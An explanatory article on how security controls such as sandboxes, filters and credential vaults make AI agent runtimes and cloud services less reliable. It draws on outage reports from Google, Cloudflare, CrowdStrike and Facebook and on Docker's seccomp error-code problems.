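# When security controls make AI agent systems less reliable

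## How a security control can make a system less reliable

A security control is any mechanism that restricts or checks what software or people may do, such as a password, a firewall, a filter on outgoing traffic, or a rule that a second person must approve a change. Adding or tightening controls is called hardening. A reliable system does its legitimate work whenever someone needs it. Security and reliability often support each other, but any control can also make a system less reliable, because it can block a legitimate request, stop working, or get in the way of a repair. This matters a lot for AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out long tasks on a computer, because they work behind several controls at once, often with nobody watching. The problem is older than agents, and one of the best-known examples comes from Google.

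*Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (Adkins, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) describes an outage of Google's internal password manager, where employees kept and shared secrets for outside services that offered no better way to log in. On September 27, 2012, the company's transport team emailed thousands of employees that the WiFi password on the commuter buses had changed. So many people tried to look up the new password that they overloaded the service, which engineers had built years earlier for a small group of system administrators. The main copy stopped responding, so the load balancer sent the traffic to the second copy, which failed in the same way.

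A restart often fixes an ordinary overload like this one. But restarting this service required a smart card for a hardware security module, a device that guards encryption keys, and the cards were in safes in different offices. The engineers in Australia could not open their safe because its combination was in the password manager. A colleague in California had memorized the combination of the safe there and fetched a card, but it produced an error message. The engineers in Australia spent an hour drilling open their safe, and their cards gave the same error. Another hour passed before the team realized that the green light on the card reader did not mean the card was the right way up. They turned it over, and the service started.

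Each protection in this story had a sensible purpose, but it seems nobody had traced the dependencies far enough to notice that the key to the password manager was, in effect, inside the password manager. The service had never failed in five years, so the on-call engineer had never dealt with an outage of it and the recovery procedure was unpractised.

### The parts of an agent runtime

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it needs a harness to open a file or fetch a web page. The harness is the program around the model that carries out its requests and returns the results. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness combines the user's request with standing instructions and sends them to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request for an action such as running a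 command. The harness performs the action, adds the output to the text so far, and sends all of it back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a final answer, and a single turn can contain hundreds of tool calls.

The model's only information about the machine is the text it gets back. If a control blocks an action and that text gives the wrong reason, the model bases its next step on that reason.

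A model may write harmful code by mistake or under an attacker's influence, so developers usually run its commands in a sandbox, which limits the files, network addresses and system functions a program can reach. Programs in the sandbox still need some network access, for instance to download software libraries. Developers often grant this through an allowlist, which permits listed destinations and blocks all others. The agent may also need credentials, the keys and tokens that prove to another service that it has permission. The harness, sandbox, credentials, network and underlying machines make up the agent runtime.

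Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a change in how the company's hosted agent service handles credentials. In the first version, the harness, the session log and the sandbox shared one container, a closed-off environment on a server. Code that the model wrote ran in the same container as the credentials, so a successful attack could have read them. The engineers then moved the credentials for many tools into a vault outside the sandbox. When the agent calls one of these tools, a proxy fetches the credential from the vault and makes the call, so neither the sandbox nor the harness ever holds the credential. This clearly improves protection against theft, but the call now succeeds only if the proxy and the vault are both working.

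A runtime may also apply different rules to different tools. Bolin explains that the sandbox in Codex covers only the command-line tool that Codex supplies, and tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits. A single task can therefore pass through controls that different people wrote and that block actions in different ways.

An office worker blocked by an overstrict firewall will notice, complain, and find a way round it or someone who can change it, but an agent running overnight may have nobody to ask. Such runs are also getting longer. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (November 2026) reported OpenAI's own estimates that agents finished 46% of research tasks of that length without human help in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to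 35%. Longer runs involve more steps, and later steps build on earlier ones. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026), a study of where agents break down, describes how a small error rate per step can make an agent that is dependable on short tasks fail almost every time on long ones. The length at which this happens varies, and web agents can stay reliable at step counts where agents that control a body in a physical or simulated world fail. The study concerns agents' own mistakes, but a security control that occasionally errs adds to the errors that build up over a run.

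### Six routes from control to failure

A security control can cause a failure in six ways. Several examples are based on Microsoft's *Security tradeoffs*, guidance for customers who build on its cloud.

1. The control blocks legitimate work. Someone writes a network rule too narrowly, and a program loses contact with a server it needs.
2. The control itself breaks. The identity provider, the service that confirms who is calling, goes down, and callers can no longer get into the systems that rely on it.
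3. The control reports a refusal misleadingly. Google's card reader showed a green light over a card that was upside down.
4. The control changes timing. A virus scanner holds a file at the moment another program needs it.
5. A permission expires. An administrator replaces a key on schedule, and programs that still hold the old one fail until they pick up the new one.
6. Protections slow recovery. After a crash, a team has to decrypt its backup before it can restore anything.

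Engineers call a wrongly blocked action a false positive, and a harmful action that gets through a false negative. Making a filter stricter usually reduces false negatives but increases false positives. A rule that is right when written may also become wrong later. If an allowlist names one exact address and the supplier moves its files to another, the work stops although nothing harmful has happened. Such a system is brittle, meaning that it tends to stop working after small or ordinary changes that it should survive.

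A security control can fail even when its rules are correct. Microsoft's guidance gives the example of a firewall that all outgoing traffic must pass through. The firewall assigns each connection a port number from a limited supply, and when the supply runs out, even legitimate new connections fail. The same guidance lists accurate system time as a critical security dependency. A digital certificate is valid only between two dates, so a machine whose clock has drifted far enough will reject a good one.

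Misleading error reports do particular damage when a program receives them, because the program acts on them. If a filter silently drops a connection, the program gets no response, treats the server as slow, and tries again. A clear "forbidden by policy" error would have stopped it after the first attempt. Google's *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* warns in its chapter on resilience that aggressive retries multiply the work caused by each failed operation and can start a cascade, in which one overloaded component causes others to fail.

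A security control can also make a system less reliable in a less obvious way, by adding delay. Each inspection takes time, and a request that passes through many small services may go through several inspections. An extra second that a person would hardly notice may cause a program with a fixed time limit to abandon the request.

Attempts to close one of these routes can open another. *Design Tradeoffs*, the fourth chapter of the same O'Reilly book, gives the example of an imaginary online shop. As a security measure, the shop uses an outside payment provider so that it doesn't have to hold customers' card numbers, but then sales stop whenever the provider is down. To keep selling during outages, the shop adds a queue that stores payments until the provider returns. But a queue held in memory can lose payments, and a queue written to disk puts card data back on the shop's own machines, where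 the law or industry rules may forbid it. An insider might also cut the link to the provider on purpose to make the queue fill up.

### Failing open, failing closed, and the arithmetic

A control that cannot reach a decision must either block the action, which is called failing closed, or let it through, which is called failing open. *Reliability, security, and AI risk*, a set of notes on the book's opening chapter, repeats the usual example of an electronic door lock in a power cut. A lock that fails open lets people leave the building safely, while one that fails closed keeps out a burglar who has cut the power. Google gives the software example of an access list that does not load. A system that puts reliability first then allows everyone access, while one that puts security first denies it to everyone.

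The chapter describes the two principles as "clearly at odds". It advises each organization to decide on the minimum security it will not compromise, and then work on making those controls reliable. On a congested network, for example, engineers can mark security traffic so that the equipment does not drop it.

How much a control costs by failing closed is a matter of multiplication. If a service needs several parts to be working at once, and they fail independently of each other, its availability is the product of theirs:

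A = a1 × a2 × ... × ak

A part that works 99.9% of the time is down for just under 9 hours a year. A service that needs five such parts is available about 99.5% of the time (0.999^5), so it is down for about 44 hours a year. Adding an equally reliable security check that fails closed, blocking requests whenever it is down, lowers availability to about 99.4% (0.999^6) and raises downtime to about 52 hours. If the check fails open instead, downtime stays at about 44 hours, but the service runs without that protection for nearly 9 hours a year. An attacker who can overload the check can choose when this happens.

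Assuming that the five parts fail independently makes little difference to this total. If their failures never overlapped, the total would be 43.8 hours a year instead of 43.7, and any overlap would reduce it. The assumption is dangerous with spare copies, though. If two copies that each work 99.9% of the time failed independently, both would be down for one millionth of the time, or about half a minute a year. But a single cause can take down both, as happened when a crowd of employees took down both copies of Google's password manager.

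False positives accumulate in a similar way. If a control wrongly blocks a fraction f of legitimate actions, the chance that a run of n actions meets at least one wrongful block is

1 - (1 - f)^n

If a filter wrongly blocks one action in a thousand (f = 0.001), the chance of at least one wrongful block is about 2% in a run of 20 actions, 26% in 300, and 63% in 1,000. A run of 300 actions is within the range Bolin gives for one turn. The agent may still complete the task by finding another way. Real filters also err at different rates for different kinds of action, as Anthropic's measurements for Claude Code show.

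Independence is a much less reliable assumption here. The formula treats every action as a fresh draw, but a fixed rule gives the same command the same answer each time. The average number of wrongful blocks per run, n × f, stays correct however the errors cluster, and for 300 actions it is 0.3. If a blocked agent keeps trying variants of the same command and collects thirty refusals, an average of 0.3 means that only one run in a hundred is blocked at all, and that run probably fails. A developer whose daily task needs the forbidden command will be blocked on every run.

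Studies of agents' own errors have also found clustering. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". In one experiment it covers, models ran a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went badly wrong and rarely recovered. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) points to one mechanism, self-conditioning, in which a model becomes more likely to make mistakes when the text it reads contains its own earlier ones. A wrongful refusal also stays in the text that the model reads at every later step. It may therefore do harm beyond the blocked action, but whether that harm is similar is a separate question.

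### Constant and sporadic failures

Some failures happen on every run, such as when a sandbox forbids a system function that a program always uses. These failures are annoying but fairly easy to diagnose, because the developer can rerun the program, removing one thing at a time until the error goes away.

A security control can make a task fail sporadically. An expiring credential causes failures only in runs that continue after it expires, and a virus scanner causes them only when it and another program try to use the same file at the same moment. These failures are easy to dismiss as chance because the task usually works when someone investigates. Confirming a fix is also slow. If a fault affects one run in fifty, it has about a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 150 runs, so an engineer needs about that many clean runs in a row to be reasonably confident that it is gone.

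Agents also fail sporadically for reasons unrelated to security controls. *The Horizon Gap* cites research on why an agent may fail at a task it has completed before, with explanations that include chance events during execution, ambiguity in the task and variation in the agent's behaviour. In OpenAI's figures, more than half of the two- to four-hour assignments were not completed without human help. If a new control causes two more failures in every hundred assignments, nobody will notice by looking at failed runs. Engineers can detect the effect with a paired comparison, running the same tasks with and without the control enough times to distinguish a small difference from chance variation.

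Restricting access to protect users' privacy can also make faults harder to diagnose. In the early version of Anthropic's agent service, a bug in the harness, lost network traffic and a dead container all looked the same from outside, as a session that had stopped responding. To tell them apart, an engineer would have had to open a command line inside the container, which was effectively ruled out because the container often held users' data. In the later design, the session log sits outside the container and records every model call, tool call and result. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* notes that engineers can reconstruct a whole run from this log.

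### Attacks cause outages too

Nothing so far shows that systems would be more reliable with fewer controls. An attack can cause the worst outage of all. An extract in *Reliability, security, and AI risk* describes how, in 2014, an attacker took over the administrative tools of Code Spaces, a company that stored other people's program code, and deleted all its data, including the backups. The company was out of business within hours, whereas the drilled safe at Google took up an afternoon's work and caused some embarrassment.

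Controls also catch honest mistakes. According to the same extracts, Google requires a second person to approve sensitive operations both to hinder malicious employees and to stop well-meaning ones from breaking something by accident, which is a common cause of outages. Sometimes one change improves both security and reliability. When Anthropic separated the sandbox from the rest of its agent service, the model's code could no longer reach the credentials, and a container crash no longer ended the session, because the harness could start a new container and carry on. O'Reilly's chapter argues that security and reliability align more often than people suppose when a team plans for security from the start, and that adding controls late increases the risk to both.

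The 44 hours in the arithmetic above include downtime from parts breaking but not from attackers. Suppose that a check that fails closed causes 9 hours of downtime a year, and that without it an intruder would take the service down for ten days once a decade. The intrusion would average 24 hours of downtime a year, so the check reduces total downtime, apart from any data theft it prevents. This comparison is hard to make in practice because an operator can read the 9 hours off a log but has to estimate the downtime from intrusions, and the better the check works, the less evidence there is for that estimate.

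## Cloud outages caused by security and policy services

Cloud companies often publish detailed accounts of their worst outages, which sometimes give the downtime caused by a security control to the minute. Several recent outages began in a service that checks traffic for a whole company and all its customers, where a single fault can stop work around the world. These faults also affect AI agents, because agents run on rented machines, download code from hosting services and call models over the internet.

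### Google Cloud, June 12, 2025

When a program asks Google Cloud to do something, such as read a file or start a machine, the request first passes through management services. They check that the caller is authorized and that the request fits the customer's policies and quotas, which are limits on how much the customer may use. The central program in this system is Service Control. A separate copy runs in each region and reads its policies from a database there.

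Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from a company whose online checkout depended on Google Cloud, reproduces Google's full incident report. On May 29, two weeks before the outage, engineers added a new kind of quota check to Service Control. They released it one region at a time, which should expose faults while they affect few customers. But the faulty part of the new code ran only when a particular kind of policy change arrived, and none arrived during the release, so the code reached every region without that part ever running.

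At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on June 12, a policy change with some fields left blank by mistake went into the databases. Quotas apply worldwide, so Google's systems copied the change to every region within seconds. Service Control read the blank fields, and the new code tried to use a value that did not exist. The code did not handle that error, so the program crashed, restarted, read the same policy and crashed again. This happened in every region at once, and customers' requests began failing with a "service unavailable" error.

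The new code also lacked a feature flag, a setting that would have let Google turn the feature on for a few projects at a time, starting with its own. Google concluded that a flag would have exposed the fault before it reached customers. The code did include a "red button" to switch off the new check. Engineers were investigating within 2 minutes and knew the cause within 10. The red button was ready after about 25 minutes and had reached every region within 40.

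Smaller regions then recovered, but in some larger ones the restart caused a second overload because many copies of Service Control started at about the same time and read from the same database. The usual remedy is randomized exponential backoff, in which each copy waits a random time before trying again, and the range of possible waits grows after every failure. If 10,000 copies read a database in the same second, it has to handle 10,000 reads a second, but if they spread their reads evenly over 100 seconds, it has to handle only 100 a second. Service Control had no such mechanism, so engineers limited how fast new copies could start and sent some of the traffic to other databases. The region us-central-1 took up to 2 hours 40 minutes to recover fully. Some products took longer, and Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025), a copy of Google's status notices, gives 7 hours 27 minutes until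 Google closed the incident.

The outage also disabled Google's system for telling customers about outages, so the first public notice came about an hour late. Some customers ran their monitoring on Google Cloud too, so they lost their alarms along with their services. At GitLab, which hosts program code for other companies, several services failed completely or almost completely. GitLab's *Incident Review* (2025) reports that the disruption lasted 2 hours 56 minutes. A coding agent that needed a file from GitLab during that time might have failed even though neither the agent nor GitLab's own software had changed.

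Google promised to split Service Control into separate modules that fail open, so it can keep serving requests when one check breaks. Failing open is an easy choice for quota checks, because an hour without them would let some customers exceed their allowance, whereas an hour without authorization checks might let strangers read customers' data. Separate modules would let Google treat the two differently, although it has not listed which checks will fail open. Google also promised to roll out globally shared data in steps, with enough time between them to notice a problem.

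### Cloudflare, November 18, 2025

Cloudflare runs a network of data centres between websites and their visitors. It delivers copies of pages from a nearby location and filters out attacks. About 20% of websites use it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025). One of its filters, Bot Management, uses a machine-learning model to score each request for signs that it came from an automated program. Website owners can block requests with suspicious scores.

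The model uses a list of traits, called features. To keep up with new kinds of bots, Cloudflare rebuilds the file containing this list every five minutes and sends it to all its machines. A change to database permissions corrupted the file, according to the post-mortem Cloudflare (2025) published on the day of the outage.

The permission change was itself a hardening measure. The database spreads its data over many machines, and users query it through front tables that pass each query on to underlying tables. Engineers wanted the queries on the underlying tables to run under each user's own account instead of a shared one, so that they could set permissions and limits more finely and stop one user's bad query from affecting others. At 11:05 UTC they made users' access to the underlying tables explicit. From then on, users who listed columns saw those in the underlying tables as well as the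 front tables.

The program that built the feature file requested such a list. It specified the table but not the database, because until then only one set of columns had ever come back. Now it received duplicates, counted them as extra features, and produced a file twice the usual size. The proxy, the program that handles each request on Cloudflare's machines, reserves memory for at most 200 features and normally uses about 60. A check in the proxy found that the new file was over the limit and returned an error. But the surrounding code was written as if this check could never fail, so the proxy crashed and visitors saw an error page. Cloudflare's post-mortem does not explain how a file of twice the usual size exceeded the limit. Doubling 60 features gives only 120, so the number of features must have more than tripled.

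At first the failure was intermittent. Engineers were applying the permission change to the database gradually, and every five minutes the query ran on some part of it, producing a bad file only if that part already had the change. The network failed when a bad file arrived and recovered when a good one did, until every database machine had the change and every file was bad. A gradual release normally limits the damage from a mistake, but this one mainly made the mistake harder to recognize, because each file went to the whole network whichever part of the database had produced it.

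Internal errors seldom behave like this, and Cloudflare staff suspected an attacker was flooding the network with traffic. The company had recently faced a series of very large attacks of this kind. Its status page, which runs entirely on other companies' equipment, also went down by coincidence, and some of the team thought someone was attacking both. Bloomberg Government's *Widespread Cloudflare Outage Blocks NJ Transit, ChatGPT Websites* (2025) mentioned the missing status page during the outage. Fox Business' *Cloudflare down* reported that Cloudflare had told Reuters about a spike in "unusual traffic".

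Cloudflare's team spent about an hour and a half on a storage service that was failing only because the proxy was failing. By 13:37, roughly two hours after the first errors, it was confident that the feature file was the cause. Google's engineers had found the cause of their June outage in ten minutes, and it probably helped that their fault was constant. Cloudflare stopped producing new files at 14:24 and had an old one in place at 14:30, which restored most traffic. A backlog of login attempts then overloaded the customer dashboard, and the last services recovered at 17:06. Cloudflare later described this as an outage of about two hours and ten minutes, but its timeline shows just over three hours between the first errors and the main recovery.

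SiliconANGLE named ChatGPT, OpenAI's video generator Sora and Anthropic's Claude among the services hit. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) published a list from the outage tracker Downdetector that also included the chatbot service Character AI. OpenAI (2025) reported that the ChatGPT, Sora and developer websites had failed for some users for about three hours, but the mobile apps and the API, through which other programs call OpenAI's models, kept working. IsDown's *Elevated errors on claude.ai* (2025), a copy of Anthropic's notices, also shows about three hours of trouble on the Claude website. An agent that called OpenAI's models through the API could therefore keep working unless it needed a website behind Cloudflare.

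OpenAI's users received either error 403, which means a server refused permission, or error 504, which means a server further along did not answer in time. The same fault could therefore make a program that received a 403 abandon its task and one that received a 504 keep trying.

### Cloudflare, December 5, 2025

Cloudflare had another outage 17 days later, while it was trying to protect customers from a newly disclosed vulnerability in React, a popular framework for building websites. Its firewall held up to 128 kilobytes of each request's contents in memory for inspection. Engineers decided to raise this limit to 1 megabyte, the default in many sites built with React, to protect as many customers as possible.

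Cloudflare's engineers released the larger limit gradually. During the release, they noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules could not handle it. Nobody needed the tool at the time and it did not affect customers' traffic, so they switched it off. They did this through a separate configuration system that cannot release changes gradually and sends them to every server within seconds. Errors began at 08:47 UTC and lasted about 25 minutes, affecting customers who accounted for about 28% of the company's web traffic (Cloudflare, 2025).

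The engineers had followed the standard procedure of using a killswitch, which quickly disables a misbehaving rule. This had worked several times before, but nobody had applied a killswitch to a rule that ran another set of rules. The killswitch correctly skipped the rule, but code in the older version of the proxy then looked for the results of the skipped rules, found nothing, and returned an error. The bug had been in the code for many years. It affected only websites that used both the older proxy and a set of protective rules that Cloudflare manages.

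Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), the plan it published two weeks later, explains why the change could go everywhere at once. New software at Cloudflare goes first to employees and then to growing shares of customers, and the release system can automatically reverse a bad version. Configuration changes had no such stages. A new setting or security rule reached 90% of servers within seconds, and the company valued this speed because attackers change their methods quickly. Turning off an idle test tool was not part of the real emergency in December, but the change still went out in seconds because the system had no slower setting. Cloudflare now accepts that near-instant changes are "rarely necessary". After the November outage, it had planned to slow them down, which it believes would have helped in December, but the work was unfinished.

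Cloudflare announced in 2026 that the work was complete. A new system, Snapstone, packages configuration changes, releases them in steps, and automatically reverses them if it detects errors. Cloudflare has also begun to divide its services into independent copies for different groups of customers. In the service that runs customers' code, changes now go to non-paying customers first, so a bad change should affect only a small percentage of them before the system withdraws it.

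Before its faulty update of July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike also released software in stages but security rules all at once. Its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that new versions of its Falcon sensor went first to its own staff and then to early adopters, while files of detection rules skipped these stages. The sensor watches for attacks from inside the core of Windows, where an error can crash the whole machine. One file contained a rule that needed 21 pieces of information, but the sensor supplied only 20. When the sensor tried to read the missing one from memory beyond the end of the list, Windows crashed. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), tests had missed the mismatch because every test rule accepted any value in the 21st field. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reports major disruption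 at hospitals and airlines and cites Microsoft's figure of about 8.5 million affected machines, under 1% of all Windows devices. CrowdStrike has since corrected the mismatch, begun releasing its rules in stages and let customers choose when to receive them.

### When security slows the repair

On October 4, 2021, Facebook's defences against intruders prolonged an outage caused by an error during routine maintenance. Facebook (2021) explained the next day that engineers had issued a command to measure the available capacity of its backbone, the private network that links its data centres, and that the command had disconnected the entire backbone. A tool meant to block dangerous commands failed to stop it because of a bug. When Communications of the ACM asked about the tool, the company said it had nothing to add.

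A second safeguard then made the outage worse. Facebook's DNS servers translate the names of its websites into numerical addresses. They stop announcing their own location to the rest of the internet if they lose contact with the data centres, because losing contact normally means that their network connection is faulty. When the backbone went down, they all stopped at once, so nobody outside could find them even though they were still running.

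The engineers could not log in remotely because both the normal network and the backup were down, and the loss of DNS had broken many of their diagnostic tools. Facebook had to send staff to the data centres, where they needed extra time to go through the secure access procedures. The buildings are hard to enter by design, and the equipment is hard to modify even with physical access. After restoring the backbone, the engineers brought services back gradually because a sudden return of traffic could have overloaded the electrical systems. They had practised this step in drills that took whole regions offline, but no drill had simulated the loss of the backbone.

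Janardhan, who wrote the company's account, defended the design: "I believe a tradeoff like this is worth it". He argued that much better security every day justifies a slower recovery from an event that should be rare. This seems reasonable, since a router that anyone in the building could reconfigure would be useful during one outage in several years and a risk the rest of the time. But whether the tradeoff is worth it depends on how much time the security measures added, and Facebook gave no figure. Staff might also have avoided some of the delay, without weakening security, if they had practised getting into the buildings with the network down.

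Cloudflare had the same problem in both of its outages. It protects its internal tools with its own security products, so a failure of its network can lock out the people who need to repair it. Emergency access existed, but only a handful of employees had it, and it worked for few tools. Cloudflare decided to change its procedures. In the November outage, customers who were not already logged in to the dashboard generally could not change their settings, because the login page used Turnstile, Cloudflare's test for telling people from bots, which was also down.

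Cloudflare has built backup authorization routes for 18 important services, and more than 200 employees took part in a drill on April 7, 2026. Each route is another way in that Cloudflare has to guard, and more people can use the routes than before. This weakens security, but less than keeping the ordinary controls weaker all year would, because the extra access is only for emergencies.

### Path, speed and bad input

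Much of the difference between these outages came from whether the control was in the path of every request, how quickly its rules spread, and how it handled bad input.

| Outage | In the path of every request? | Speed of spread | Behaviour on bad input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | Yes, for requests to its cloud services | Worldwide within seconds | Crashed repeatedly |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Yes | New file every five minutes, sent to the whole network | New proxy crashed; old proxy gave every request a score of zero |
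| Cloudflare, December 2025 | Yes, on sites with the managed rules | Whole network within seconds | Old proxy returned errors; new proxy kept working |
| Facebook, October 2021 | No, the tool checked engineers' commands | No new rules involved | Let a harmful command through |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | No, but it ran inside the core of Windows | Millions of machines within 78 minutes | Crashed the machine |

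A control in the path of every request can stop all of them when it breaks. Facebook's audit tool was not in that path, and its bug would have gone unnoticed if nobody had issued a harmful command. But a control outside the path can also cause an outage. CrowdStrike's sensor did not have to approve web requests, yet its failure stopped everything on the machine because it ran in the core of the operating system. Asking what else stops when a control fails is therefore more useful than asking only whether it is in the request path.

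Google, Cloudflare and CrowdStrike all released software in stages but sent out the data that controlled it much faster. A staged release can only reveal faults triggered by the data in use at the time, and Google's new code did not process the kind of policy that triggered its fault until June 12. Even engineers who worked quickly could not contain a bad rule once it was released. Google's engineers found the cause in ten minutes, but Service Control had been crashing in every region for most of that time. If Google had sent the policy to one region and waited half an hour, its engineers would have understood the fault before it reached a second region.

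Delaying a rule that defends against an ongoing attack gives the attacker more time, so a company may reasonably accept some risk of an outage to deploy it quickly. That risk is much harder to justify for a quota policy or an unused test tool, which caused the outages in June and December.

The clearest evidence on bad input comes from Cloudflare, because two versions of its proxy were in use and received the same data. In November the new version crashed. The old one kept passing traffic but gave every request a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked bots turned away many real visitors, while websites that didn't use the scores were unaffected. In December only the old version failed. The new proxy is written in Rust, a programming language whose strict rules prevent the December error, but Rust still lets a programmer make the program stop when a check fails, which is what happened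 in November. Cloudflare now forbids that instruction outside test and build code, and uses AI reviewers to look for violations.

Even a single company may want its controls to fail in different ways. During the November outage, Cloudflare's email filter lost one of its data sources but kept delivering mail, with less accurate spam detection. Its Access service, which controls logins to customers' internal applications, showed an error page to most people who tried to log in, and none of those failed attempts reached the applications. Both responses seem right, because a little extra spam does far less harm than an intruder in a company's systems.

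Cloudflare's new rule for bad configuration is to "fail stale", which means keeping the last version that worked. If there is none, the system fails open or closed, depending on the product. In November, this rule would have left the bot filter with a list of features a few minutes old, with almost no loss of security. The loss grows if nobody notices that the system is rejecting updates, because the filter falls further behind the attackers each day while everything appears to work. Some controls have no earlier version to fall back on. A tool like Facebook's, which judges commands one at a time, still has to block or allow a command that it cannot assess.

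## System-call restrictions in Docker and in gVisor at Tencent

The outages at Google and Cloudflare stopped work across whole networks. A control inside a single machine can also stop work, and people may take longer to identify it as the cause because only some programs fail. Many of these controls act on system calls, the requests a program makes to the kernel, which is the core of the operating system. A program can do arithmetic in its own memory without the kernel, but it needs system calls to open a file, start another program or send data over a network. Linux has more than 300 system calls, each with its own name and number.

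Docker is a widely used system for running programs in containers. All the containers on a machine normally share one kernel, so a flaw in how the kernel handles a system call may let code in one container take over the machine and the other containers on it. Restricting system calls prevents code in a container from exploiting some of these flaws.

One way to restrict system calls is with seccomp, a Linux feature that checks each call against a filter before the kernel carries it out. Docker's default filter is an allowlist that blocks about 44 calls. A program that makes a blocked call gets an error code instead of a result.

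gVisor, an open-source sandbox that began at Google, instead intercepts every system call and carries it out in a substitute kernel, which runs as an ordinary program and makes only limited use of the real one. Its documentation lists the drawbacks as "reduced application compatibility and higher per-system call overhead". The documentation also argues that a reliable filter for arbitrary, unknown programs is extremely difficult to write. This is a serious problem with AI agents, because nobody knows in advance what code they will write or download.

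### How a wrong error code broke updated programs

Most programs reach the kernel through a C library, a shared collection of basic functions. Because the library has to work on both old and new kernels, its developers usually make it try an improved system call first and fall back on an older one if the new one is missing. A kernel that lacks a call returns the error ENOSYS, "function not implemented". The error EPERM, "operation not permitted", means the kernel has the call but the program isn't allowed to do what it requested.

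Docker's filter returned EPERM for every call that was not on its list, including calls that did not exist when its authors wrote the list. The resulting failure took several steps:

1. Linux gained a new call, such as clone3, which starts processes and threads (parts of a program that run side by side).
2. A new version of the C library tried clone3 first and kept the older call, clone, as a fallback.
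3. Someone updated the software inside a container but left Docker and its filter as they were.
4. A program in the container tried to start a thread. The library called clone3, which was not on the filter's list, and got EPERM.
5. The library treated EPERM as final and never tried clone, which the filter would have allowed. The program could not start the thread.

In a bug report from the identity-management project FreeIPA, *[azure] clone3 and glibc 2.34 in container*, a program that keeps a machine's clock accurate stopped with the message "pthread_create() failed", which did not mention a security filter. The host machine's log recorded that seccomp had intercepted call number 435, clone3.

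The call faccessat2 caused a more confusing failure. It checks whether a program may use a file, so "not permitted" looks like a real answer. Weimer (2020), in *libseccomp*, showed that after an update of the C library in a container, a test wrongly reported that the directory for temporary files was not readable. In Alpine Linux's *Strange problems with make on alpine:edge*, a user described a build tool that reported "Operation not permitted" for one command after another, even though the user was logged in as the administrator and the same commands worked when typed by hand. An AI agent that got this message would probably start checking file permissions, even though they were correct.

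These failures could also occur when nobody at the affected company had changed anything. Alpine Linux, a small version of Linux that many container images use as their base, began using faccessat2 in June 2021. GitLab's *It's time to update Docker Engine* (2021) describes problems with the company's automated jobs after a standard image for the Ruby programming language moved to the new Alpine. The image kept its old label, ruby:2.7, so jobs that requested that label got different contents. GitLab first switched to a label that named the previous Alpine version, then upgraded Docker on its machines. Upgrading was harder where Docker ran inside Docker. Alpine Linux's *Release Notes for Alpine 3.14.0* warned that a single layer without the fix was enough to cause the failure.

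Most containers had avoided such problems for years. A contributor to *RFC*, a mailing-list discussion about turning off clone3 in the C library, wrote that application containers "usually just get lucky" because their programs don't need the blocked calls. That changed when the library began using a new call, clone3, to start threads, which many programs do.

### The repairs in runc and Docker

A proposed addition to the Linux kernel's documentation, published by LWN, describes EPERM as a legitimate result that should not trigger a fallback. The C library could in principle have treated EPERM as another sign that a call was missing, but it would then also have tried to bypass intentional refusals.

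The developers of runc, the program Docker uses to start containers, discussed the alternatives in *seccomp filter should return ENOSYS for unknown syscalls*. One participant preferred a list of forbidden calls, which would let new calls through by default and so fail open. Others wanted to keep the allowlist. They thought failing closed was right and only the error code was wrong, because the filter returned the same code for calls its developers had rejected and calls they had never heard of. Returning ENOSYS for unknown calls would imitate an older kernel, which C libraries already had code to handle.

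Returning ENOSYS for every blocked call would have caused other problems, because programs expect EPERM from some calls that Docker blocks on purpose. The developer Aleksa Sarai, writing as cyphar (2021) in *seccomp*, found a way to guess which calls were new from their numbers, which Linux assigns roughly in the order it adds the calls. Sarai put a short check at the front of every filter that blocks by default. The check returns ENOSYS if a call's number is higher than any number the filter mentions. It added about 10 instructions to a filter of about 900, and the project merged it on January 31, 2021. The change did not weaken security, because the unknown call still does not run.

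The guess fails when a filter includes a newer call but not an older one. This happened with clone3 (number 435) because Docker's list already contained faccessat2 (number 439). The new check therefore treated clone3 as a call that Docker had considered and rejected, and programs kept getting EPERM.

Gravi and Berrangé (2021), in *[20.10 backport] seccomp*, added a specific rule for clone3. Docker's filter reads the options passed to the older clone call and refuses calls that would create new namespaces, which are separate views of the system's resources. Simply allowing clone3 would have bypassed this check, because its options are in a block of memory that the filter cannot read. Docker now returns ENOSYS for clone3 in ordinary containers, so the library falls back on clone and the filter can check the options. Docker released this rule on October 25, 2021.

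The failures reduced security somewhat while they lasted, because people turned the filter off to get their work done. One developer whose Fedora containers failed noted that the containers worked with seccomp disabled. Another, who had the same problem with a different system call, ran the container in privileged mode, which removes the filter and most other restrictions. The developer called this a hack.

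### A filter that could not see enough

On April 29, 2026, researchers disclosed a flaw in the Linux kernel's cryptographic functions that let an ordinary program gain administrator rights. A program in a container could also use it to affect other containers on the same machine. Most Linux distributions had no fix ready, so Docker (2026) tried to block containers from reaching the vulnerable functions.

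A filter rule could do this for most programs. But many 32-bit programs make all their network requests through one older call, socketcall, and keep the details in memory that seccomp cannot read, so Docker could only allow or block the whole call. Its engineers assumed that only old programs still needed socketcall, and on May 1 they released a version that blocked it. This broke networking for a lot of 32-bit software. In the release notes, Docker listed the game-server tool SteamCMD and some programs that use Wine, which runs Windows software on Linux. It offered a looser filter as a workaround but warned that containers using it could still exploit the flaw.

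Five days later, Docker moved the restriction to AppArmor and SELinux, two security modules inside the kernel. They act when the kernel creates a network connection point, whichever call led to it, so they can block the dangerous type without blocking the others. The 32-bit programs worked again. However, the new rules work only on hosts that use one of these modules, and Docker's SELinux support is off by default. Unlike the repair for clone3, this one weakened security on some machines, because a host with neither module was exposed through socketcall again until its owner updated the kernel.

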